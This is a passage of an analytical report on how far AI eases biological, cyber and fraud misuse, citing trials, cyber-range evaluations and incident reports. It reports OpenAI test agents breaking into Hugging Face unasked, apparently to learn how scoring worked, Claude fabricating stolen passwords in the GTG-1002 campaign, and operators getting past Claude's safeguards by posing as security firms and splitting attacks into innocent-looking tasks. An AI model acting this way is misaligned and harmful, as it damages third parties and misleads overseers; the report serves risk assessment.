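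The main measure was how many people finished all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so. We can conclude little from this comparison alone because so few people finished. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

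AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. In that task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of people without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps in the last four tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

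Both groups did badly at assembling DNA. The models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group rated the models as less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

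How much participants used the models does not clearly explain the results. People who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were people who uploaded more pictures. Two in five of those with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Four hours of training and eight weeks of practice did not obviously give participants the skill needed to get good laboratory help from a model.

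The trial by Hong and colleagues was easier than a real attack in some ways. They gave participants things an attacker would have to find, including the laboratory, equipment and materials. They simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to combine them into one continuous project. The trial was harder in other ways, because a real attacker could ask for help online and take longer than eight weeks. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current systems could do.

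AI looked more helpful in a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the pilot produced very little data. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would be in the AI group by chance about a quarter of the time.

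After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, but it describes only one success beyond the original one, which would make two. Staff also offered help to anyone who got stuck, so the figures are poor evidence about people working alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and claim only that its results are consistent with AI improving practical skill.

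The researchers' account of their preparations is more informative than the totals. They first tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, expecting that beginners would prefer a demonstration to text. Volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The text version that replaced it was more reliable, though some participants lost time reading its very long answers.

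### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who agree about these results still disagree about whether they will last. Some think laboratory work is hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, which no text can convey, while others think good enough instructions would be enough.

In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley used the history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes to argue that a programme can gather the relevant information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on less tangible factors. She applies this argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main example is the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Its staff had detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed at another institute, but they took five years to produce it. They could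 fill the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the local equipment and conditions took three years of further experiments.

On her account, tacit knowledge includes more than tricks that someone could have written down. A scientist may handle a sample in a way that affects the result without realizing it. A team can collectively know things that no member knows alone, and can lose that knowledge when it breaks up. The way an organization is run can also help or hinder learning, and secret programmes usually hinder it. AI can supply instructions and suggest what went wrong, but she thinks a beginner will not be able to tell when the suggestion is mistaken.

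She also complains that most assessments stop at the design of a dangerous agent. Somebody still has to produce it in quantity, keep it stable and spread it, and each of these stages needs different skills. The American and Soviet programmes both lost batches to contamination and had agents fail partway through development.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* takes the same position, but stresses access to equipment and materials as well as skill. It cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti counted in a different way and got about 89,000, which shows how uncertain the number is.

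By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments have exaggerated the barrier. They point out that people without formal training, such as the Norwegian extremist who made the explosives for his 2011 attack, sometimes carry out difficult technical work, and that scientists have written extensively about how to construct pathogens. From such cases they list "elements of success", the things a guide would have to convey. They report that three AI models released in 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA bought from a supplier.

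Brent and McKelvey tested the guidance, but not whether a beginner could follow it. The Norwegian example is about chemistry, where, as Danzig said of Aum Shinrikyo, a recipe helps more than it does with bacteria. Still, the example is evidence against any general rule that complicated and dangerous work requires an apprenticeship.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument from historical cases is stronger for attacks with agents like anthrax than for attacks with contagious viruses. Soviet staff at the Stepnogorsk factory were trying to make an anthrax weapon in bulk for military use. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so an attacker who wants many casualties has to produce and disperse a lot of it. Someone with a contagious virus might need only a little, and could then avoid several of the stages at which the Soviet staff struggled.

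The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports both sides. Few novices finished, with or without AI, which is what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. But more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which is supposed to depend on a careful hand and a trained eye. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that people have to learn such work from a mentor. The trouble with assembling DNA arose at least partly because the models gave wrong answers about sequences and materials. That information can be written down, and a better model could get it right.

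The dispute is mainly about whether wrong information or a lack of bench skill was the chief obstacle for participants. If it was wrong information, many more participants should finish in a repeat of the trial with current models, but the result should be about the same if they lacked bench skill. The existing data can't settle the question, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and some tasks were open only to people who had completed others.

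Automation might reduce the bench skill that some actors need. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA with the expected sequence. In another system, AI models directed a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do. An actor would still need access to such a machine. For a lone novice, getting access may be no easier than learning to use a pipette, but it might be much easier for a group with money or a member who works in the right laboratory.

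### Getting the materials

Hong and colleagues left acquiring materials out of their trial, and Anthropic's trials involved planning but no actual acquisition. So the human studies provide almost no direct evidence on whether AI helps anyone get dangerous materials.

Most of the discussion concerns companies that make DNA to order. An attacker who wants to build a virus from its sequence must turn the sequence into physical DNA, and a supplier can refuse to help. Suppliers can check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order and whether the sequence belongs to something dangerous. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis the natural place for a safeguard because it lies between a design on a computer and anything that could infect someone.

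The checks have gaps. Many screening systems have relied heavily on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences. AI can now design sequences that do the same job as natural ones but look quite different, and a system that checks only for resemblance may pass them. Benchtop machines that make DNA are also becoming more common, and their owners can make some DNA without ordering it from a company. Supplier checks also don't cover people who take a natural sample or already work with the material.

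Rules on screening synthetic DNA orders vary by country and have changed over time. In 2024 the United States published a framework under which federally funded scientists were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and in May 2025 a presidential order called for officials to revise or replace it. British guidance, also from 2024, was voluntary. A condition on research grants does not directly bind people who buy DNA with their own money, though it may encourage suppliers to screen all customers.

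Some evidence suggests that AI can help people get round the checks. Chan and colleagues report computer tests in which every AI agent scored above the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, evading synthesis screening and programming a laboratory robot. This is worrying, particularly because greater knowledge would then weaken a barrier that assessors often treat as separate. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge, makes the same point in defending tests of knowledge. It adds that outsourcing and automation may also make materials and equipment less of an obstacle in future.

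Even if a model scores high on the evasion test, a user may still fail to obtain a working sequence. The supplier may check the customer as well as the order, and someone would have to test in a laboratory whether the disguised sequence still works. People who already know how to test their designs are therefore best placed to exploit this kind of help.

### The record on intent

Very few people have attempted a biological attack. In 1984 members of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon with *Salmonella*, making 751 people ill and killing nobody. Aum Shinrikyo attempted attacks in the early 1990s, and in 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. There have been other plots and smaller incidents, but so few that discussions of the subject keep returning to these three cases.

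In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue from the thin record that hypothetical AI-enabled attacks have distracted the American government from weapons that states already possess or use, such as the chloropicrin that Russia has used in Ukraine. They want analysts to test a scenario's assumptions against real incidents before basing policy on it. They also report that the United States stopped funding a University of Maryland database of such incidents in 2024. The researchers still collect data but can no longer afford to maintain the database, so this evidence may get worse.

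Their advice is sound, but a record this short is consistent with quite different levels of risk. Suppose no private group has deliberately started a deadly epidemic in the past 50 years. If the true risk were 0.15 per cent a year, which is Righetti's baseline, the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic would be about 93 per cent. If the risk were seven times as high, at 1.05 per cent a year, the chance would still be about 59 per cent. Even at 6 per cent a year, it would be about one in twenty.

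The record also doesn't show why attempts are so rare. If hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, AI makes little difference, but it could matter a great deal if some people have used guns and bombs only because they thought a virus was too difficult.

States can often afford the people and facilities that a lone attacker lacks, so whether they build a biological weapon depends mainly on whether they want one. A technology can make a weapon much easier to produce without giving a state any reason to want it. Cross and Carus (2025) consider whether new technology could start a biological arms race, and weigh it against other influences on what states adopt, such as a weapon's military usefulness and the interests of bureaucracies.

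### Why trained users may matter more than novices

Most of the best-known trials recruited beginners. This was a reasonable response to the fear that AI would let anybody make a biological weapon, and beginners are easier to recruit and compare. But there is a good case that people with some training deserve more attention.

A novice lacks nearly everything on the list, and would still lack most of it after getting help with planning and knowledge. A graduate student in a neighbouring field may already have bench skill, a place to work and a plausible reason to order materials. If she lacks only knowledge of an unfamiliar organism, or someone to ask when an experiment fails, AI offers her what she is missing. She can also ask sharper questions than a novice and is more likely to notice a bad answer.

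Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, and that experts can use it to work in neighbouring fields. They expect specialists working on their own subject to gain mainly speed and help with troubleshooting. A group can also divide the work, so that one member's improved knowledge helps another who has the practical skill.

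OpenAI's 2024 trial is consistent with this, since the experts' accuracy rose more than the students', though neither change was statistically significant. Anthropic's trials with experts found larger effects. But all of these trials ended with written work. Chan and colleagues mention that junior researchers completed successful experiments with CRISPR-GPT, a gene-editing assistant, but we can't tell from this how they would have done without it. We would most like to see a trial like Hong and colleagues', but with participants who have already spent a year or two in a laboratory.

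Models will probably be able to help a half-trained person through a long procedure some time before they can help a complete beginner. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial would learn about the danger late.

Novices far outnumber biologists. The United States has over 300 million people and perhaps 200,000 with doctorates in biology. If one person in a million wanted to cause a mass killing, whatever their education, the country would have about 300 such novices and probably no such biologist. Novices therefore shouldn't be ignored, but very few could meet the remaining conditions, and the two groups may not be equally willing. In Righetti's baseline, biologists accounted for most of the risk despite their small number.

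Trained people can also work with biological design tools, which are of little use to anyone else. Scientists have used models trained on genetic sequences to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange says that some outperformed the best natural ones, and that the most unusual differed by 7 per cent from anything known in nature. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reasonably described such tools as brittle in 2024, but these results have made part of that judgement out of date.

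The AI-designed phages are not human pathogens, and Chan and colleagues cite work suggesting that they stayed close to known phages. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen and scientists confirmed that it worked. Such a pathogen would need to infect people, multiply, spread and survive outside the body, and designing for all of these at once is difficult. But in an analysis that Chan and colleagues describe, 61.5 per cent of the leading biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so someone with the training to use them would often not need permission.

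### Which conditions AI has eased

The evidence supports different conclusions for different conditions and people. In the table, a "trained user" is someone with a biology degree and real laboratory experience.

| Condition | Novices | Trained users |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Eased, on the evidence of small trials by a developer | Eased, though graders still found the best plans less than fully viable |
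| Written knowledge | Clearly eased; Zhang and colleagues found accuracy rising from about 5 to 17 per cent | Probably eased, most of all outside the user's own speciality |
| Bench skill | Some help with early steps and growing cells; Hong and colleagues found no increase in the number who finished | Largely untested; many already have it |
| Materials | Untested with real people | Possibly eased, on the evidence of computer tests of screening |
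| Intent | No direct evidence of a change | No direct evidence of a change |

For a novice, an assessor can usually mark "has instructions" as met if the person has a capable model that will answer. "Practical skill" should stay unknown or unmet until there is evidence about that person, because 73 of the 77 people who had AI and a free laboratory failed to finish the central tasks. A trained user with a laboratory may already have met every condition but one without AI. If the missing condition was knowledge, the same model could give her everything she needs, even though it leaves the novice's case undecided.

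## Cyber misuse: from test ranges to defended networks

The gap between logical and causal possibility is narrower in computer crime than in biology, because the instructions and the tool can be the same thing. A biology graduate who has correct instructions may still be a long way from producing a working virus. But a program that exploits a flaw in a mail server is a text file, and anyone with a working copy can run it against a server on another continent without a laboratory or a supplier of materials.

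Attempts are also cheap to repeat. Someone whose cell culture dies may lose weeks of work, while someone whose password guess fails loses a second. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At *p* = 0.02, a hundred independent attempts give a chance of about 87 per cent that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a hundred companies that have installed the same update will all resist an attack on the flaw it repairs. But a criminal who wants money can usually move on to companies that haven't installed it. "A breach of this bank" and "a breach of some business" are different values of *H*, and the second is much easier to achieve.

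Very few people have attempted a biological attack, but criminals and spies have been breaking into computers for decades, so an assessor of cyber risk can often mark motive as met. Cyberattacks were causally possible for many actors long before language models existed, so a recorded attack that involved AI seldom shows that AI made it possible. The open questions are who else can now attack, which better-defended targets have come within reach, and how many more attacks there will be.

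### Conditions that software does not remove

An attacker still needs several things:

- Access, meaning a way into the target, such as a stolen password or a neglected server that faces the internet.
- Reliability over many steps, because most serious attacks are long and each step depends on earlier ones.
- Enough time before a defender intervenes, which the attacker can gain by hiding or by finishing quickly.
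- Infrastructure, including servers to attack from, a capable model that will cooperate, and a way to pay for both.
- A way to turn access into gain. A thief with a million customer records has earned nothing until somebody pays for them.

Zhang's profile of a threat actor covers infrastructure and money, but an attacker's access and time also depend on the target. The same attacker may go unnoticed for an hour inside one company and a month inside another.

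### A 32-step attack without defenders

The best-known public evidence on reliability comes from a *cyber range*, an isolated network that people or AI systems can attack safely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

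According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of those nine by chance about 18 per cent of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished it, because it got stuck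 in the part that simulates ordinary office computers. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones (The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*).

These results may understate what the models can do. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview kept improving with larger budgets up to that cap.

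The range is also easier to attack than a real network. AISI gives the model network access at the start, there are no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. So the range tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses over many steps when researchers supply the access, time and infrastructure. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has been given network access, but says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

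Even if a model made no technical mistakes, defenders could greatly lower its chance of completing a 32-step attack, because a small chance of being caught at each step compounds just as a small error rate does.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested models against a defended network. Each model had its own attacking machine but no supporting software, and only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen scored actions confirmed in the network's logs rather than relying on the models' own reports. Testing without supporting software shows what a model can do alone, but real attackers have no reason to go without it.

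### A hardened network

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with automated protection on its computers and no deliberately planted route in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, without any hints about how to do it.

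OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per solution of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours, and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours. The two models' overall success rates may be below 100 per cent, because completed runs exclude any that stopped early. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol had been the best model on The Last Ones only five months earlier.

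Zero Energy still supplies some of the conditions, though fewer than The Last Ones. No security team was watching, and nobody responded to alarms. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and one important Windows protection was also off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had intended the models to break into the outward-facing computers first, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them reach protected internal services without doing so. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can find its own way through a well-built network, but weaker evidence that it can get into one from outside.

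Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The two statements are compatible because they concern different targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports Haigh's remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

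An attacker without access to Astra may not have to wait long for a similar model. In its July analysis, AISI found that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects downloadable models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. A "blocked" mark in this field may therefore go out of date within half a year if it depends on restricted access to the best models.

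### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Test ranges cannot show how attackers use AI against real organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the most discussed case of such use. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

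Claude scanned the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

The human operators chose the targets and built the framework, which connected Claude to ordinary security tools and divided the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. They got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. They also decided when to move from scanning to attacking and which data to take.

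The AI's share of the work, 80 to 90 per cent, does not measure how much it contributed to the attacks' success. People did the rest, which included choosing the targets and deceiving the model, and the campaign would not have happened without it. A well-funded state group could also have hired more hackers, so the AI's clearest contribution was to save labour. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now mount attacks on this scale. That may be true, but this campaign is weak evidence for it because professionals ran it.

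Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic describes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some researchers have urged caution because there was little independent validation, according to the training company AI CERTs. Their caution is reasonable, since Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other investigators could look for on their own networks. It estimated the AI's share of the work from its own records, which cover only Claude, and it sells AI, which it recommends for defence. But a company gains little by announcing that spies got past its safeguards and that its model produced made-up results. It is sensible to accept the outline of the campaign and treat the figure of "80 to 90 per cent"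 for the AI's share as a rough estimate.

### What attackers did with AI in 2026

Later cases cover conditions the test ranges leave out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left there. Credentials from this search and a second automated one led to most of the confirmed breaches linked to the criminal. Because the search covered so many apps, its success did not depend on any particular app containing a secret.

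A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software. If a product had, the agents modified and rebuilt the software until it went undetected. Defenders have long relied on each detection forcing attackers to spend time and money building new tools, and the group had automated much of that work.

Attackers have also stolen access to the AI services they use. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion network stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Amazon later found a campaign in which attackers used stolen keys to run AI that searched for more keys (The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*).

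The criminals made money from their access in familiar ways, by selling card details and threatening to publish data unless the victim paid. AI shortened the earlier stages. In one case, an attacker used one developer's stolen credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But the criminals still had to find buyers or persuade victims to pay.

It is less clear how much skill these attackers needed. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3 per cent of these accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, and that the difference now lies in orchestration, the ability to organize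 AI agents into a working attack.

In July 2026, four months after the period that Anthropic studied, a developer released much of that orchestration as a free download called ARTEX. The software tests a network's security by attacking it, and it connects several AI agents to whichever language model the user chooses. The FBI warned in November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August and that some had gained privileged access in under three hours. It also warned that the software let people with minimal expertise run complex attacks (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*). ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, but defenders may not have time to respond to it. An attacker who finishes quickly enough doesn't need to hide, so a row that reads "can avoid detection" would be too narrow.

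Police in South Korea arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organizations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. However, other prominent users of ARTEX were espionage groups, which are experienced. Their success shows that the tool works for skilled users, but the FBI's statement about minimal expertise needs separate evidence.

News reports often confuse attempts with breaches. In one campaign, a group tried to get into the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 customers of a backup service. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attack "enabled access" to them, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the figure counts attempts. Investigators confirmed at least 162 compromised customers, about 7 per cent, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. In another campaign,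 iAfrica reports at least nine compromised organizations among more than 200 targets, which is already a serious amount of crime, while The Vanguard USA reports that the same group breached about 140 targets in 11 days.

The attackers did not use the models that perform best on AISI's ranges. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models, and the FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and do not refuse when a user describes an attack as a security test. Another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, did worse on The Last Ones in July than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never finished it. A model that fails on the range can still be useful to criminals because they can try it on thousands of targets instead of just one.

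### A breach with no malicious user

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its production database (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Nobody had asked them to attack the company. In August, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked.

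This was not misuse because no user was malicious, but the victim's systems were just as compromised. If an assessor shows that no actor wants to attack a hospital, that rules out misuse as a cause of such harm, but a badly contained test could still cause it. This risk needs its own table, with rows for what the agents could reach and who was watching them.

The table leaves out motive, but people are still responsible for the decisions that put the agents in a position to do this. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* quotes a security executive who thinks calling such agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame".

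### Where AI lowers an attacker's costs

Many attacks were already possible without AI, so it helps to ask which ones AI makes worth attempting. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for this in 2025. They divide an attack into stages and look for where AI reduces the resources an attacker needs, including time, effort and skill. Zhang cites their work among approaches that consider attackers' strategies and constraints, whereas most tests examine a model in isolation.

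It matters which stage of an attack AI makes cheaper, because even a large percentage saving on a cheap stage barely lowers the total cost. Suppose an attempt costs a criminal $5,000, has a 2 per cent chance of success and brings in $100,000 if it succeeds. The expected return is $2,000, so the criminal loses an average of $3,000 per attempt. If $4,500 of the cost is skilled labour to find a way in, and AI does that work for almost nothing, the cost falls to about $500 and the attempt makes an average profit of about $1,500. The criminal now has a reason to attack repeatedly, although the chance of success has not changed.

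If the $4,500 was instead the cost of laundering the proceeds, an AI that finds a way in for free saves only $500. The attempt still costs $4,500 for an expected return of $2,000, so a sensible criminal doesn't try. The AI would get the same benchmark score in both cases.

The recorded attacks suggest that AI has lowered the cost of searching for weaknesses, adapting tools and sorting stolen data. There is less evidence that it has made extortion or selling data much cheaper. AISI's figure of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra covers only the cost of running the model. A real attacker would also have to pay for servers, failed attempts and somebody's time.

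The framework works best for attackers whose decisions depend on cost. A spy agency may pay almost anything to get into one ministry, so a cheaper attack may not change whether it tries. It may then matter more whether AI raises the chance of success or frees skilled staff to attack another ministry as well. Phishing and impersonation fraud raise similar questions about cost, but the main obstacle there is convincing the victim.

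### Defenders with the same tools

The marginal risk of a cyber-capable model depends partly on the attacks it helps prevent. Two British government pilots used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems, ITPro reports. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a test version of its research platform. It found a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

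Defenders have some advantages. They can give a model their source code and network plans, run it openly for weeks, and sometimes use a new model before the public can. When a software maker patches a flaw and its customers install the patch, no attacker can use that flaw against them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, also recommends using AI to detect intrusions and automate the response, which could help against an attack that takes less than three hours.

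But defenders have conditions to meet too. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and a hospital may not be able to switch off an old machine or test an urgent update within hours. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard every way in, and that defenders cannot fully trust unreliable AI tools on important systems. An attacker can tolerate an agent that crashes 19 servers in 20 attempts, but the owner of those servers can't use a tool that fails that often.

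Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. The NCSC says only that advanced AI has "the potential to shift the balance in favour of attackers" (ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*). The effect probably differs between organizations. A bank with a large security team may become safer while a small supplier that never installs updates becomes easier to attack, and an average across the two would not show either change.

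### The "Critical" designation of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity", in a statement that the commentator Goryachev quotes. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, and Astra was the first model to reach it. The designation is a judgement about what the model can do, and does not mean that a disastrous attack is now likely.

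A model can meet the threshold in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a general goal. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the definition has no counterfactual, meaning it doesn't compare the model's abilities with what attackers could do without it. It also doesn't mention an attacker or specify who can use the model or what an attack would gain.

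The evidence for the designation fits that definition. Goryachev reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws on which its predecessor scored 78.5 per cent, and that it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during OpenAI's own tests. The testing company Irregular set it challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with Astra. Astra still failed more than a third of the easy challenges, but the threshold is based on what a model can do and sets no minimum success rate. AISI's later results on Zero Energy also support the designation, because the models there had to find their own route from a general goal.

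The designation was a good reason for OpenAI to restrict access and strengthen its safeguards. Estimating how much Astra adds to the risk also requires knowing who can use it with its safeguards off, what those people could do with other tools, and how quickly their targets would respond.

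## Fraud: a harm that already happens

In 2025 people sent just over a million complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, the office where the FBI collects reports of online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts their losses at $20.9 billion, of which fraud accounts for $17.7 billion. Fraud is therefore causally possible. Plenty of people want to commit it, enough of their targets reply, and victims can pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

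Fraudsters already use AI. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily.

All the conditions for fraud are met with or without AI, so a more useful question is how much AI changes the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the average loss per success.

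AI can also make each fraud attempt cheaper. If a gang replaces ten paid writers with software and keeps the savings, its victims lose no more than before, but total losses rise if the gang spends the savings on contacting more people.

### Which steps AI eases

A fraudster has to find targets, contact them, gain their trust, take a payment and move the money out of reach. This can take months in romance-baiting, where the fraudster befriends or courts someone by text, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For their study of these scams, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job.

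AI can make it much easier to research a target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a tool built on GPT-4o searched the web for information about each participant. The tool found accurate and useful information in 88 per cent of cases. Such research matters less in romance-baiting, where workers ask the target about their job, family and investments during the first few conversations.

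AI can also write an opening message in almost any language. But the fraudster still needs an account that the platform has not closed, and the compounds buy other people's identities to register accounts.

Gaining trust takes much more work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff made contact with targets and built relationships with them, though other compounds may differ. Workers routinely paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT and ask for a reply, or use it to translate and polish their own. They also use face-swapping software in short video calls to convince victims that they are who they claim to be.

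Once a victim trusts the worker, senior staff take over to get the money. Insiders said this stage was too important to leave to software. AI can save little on the fake investment sites, which were already cheap. One trafficked worker had heard that a copy cost a little over $200. Banks can also stop a fraud at this point. An 85-year-old retired doctor who had clicked on a link in a phishing experiment told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

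The money then has to go through a chain of accounts that investigators cannot easily follow. Laundering was not among the uses of AI that Gressel and colleagues found in the compounds.

So AI has mostly eased the first three steps, and the last two now seem to limit fraud more. Suppose a gang's senior staff can handle 200 victims a month, and its other workers bring them exactly 200. If AI doubles the number of people who are ready to invest, the gang can still rob only 200 of them a month until it trains more senior staff. But it can choose the richest 200, so AI might raise the average loss before it raises the number of victims.

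The scam compounds had not fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. This could change quickly, since the price of AI keeps falling and police raids make the compounds more expensive to run.

### Asking a model how to commit fraud

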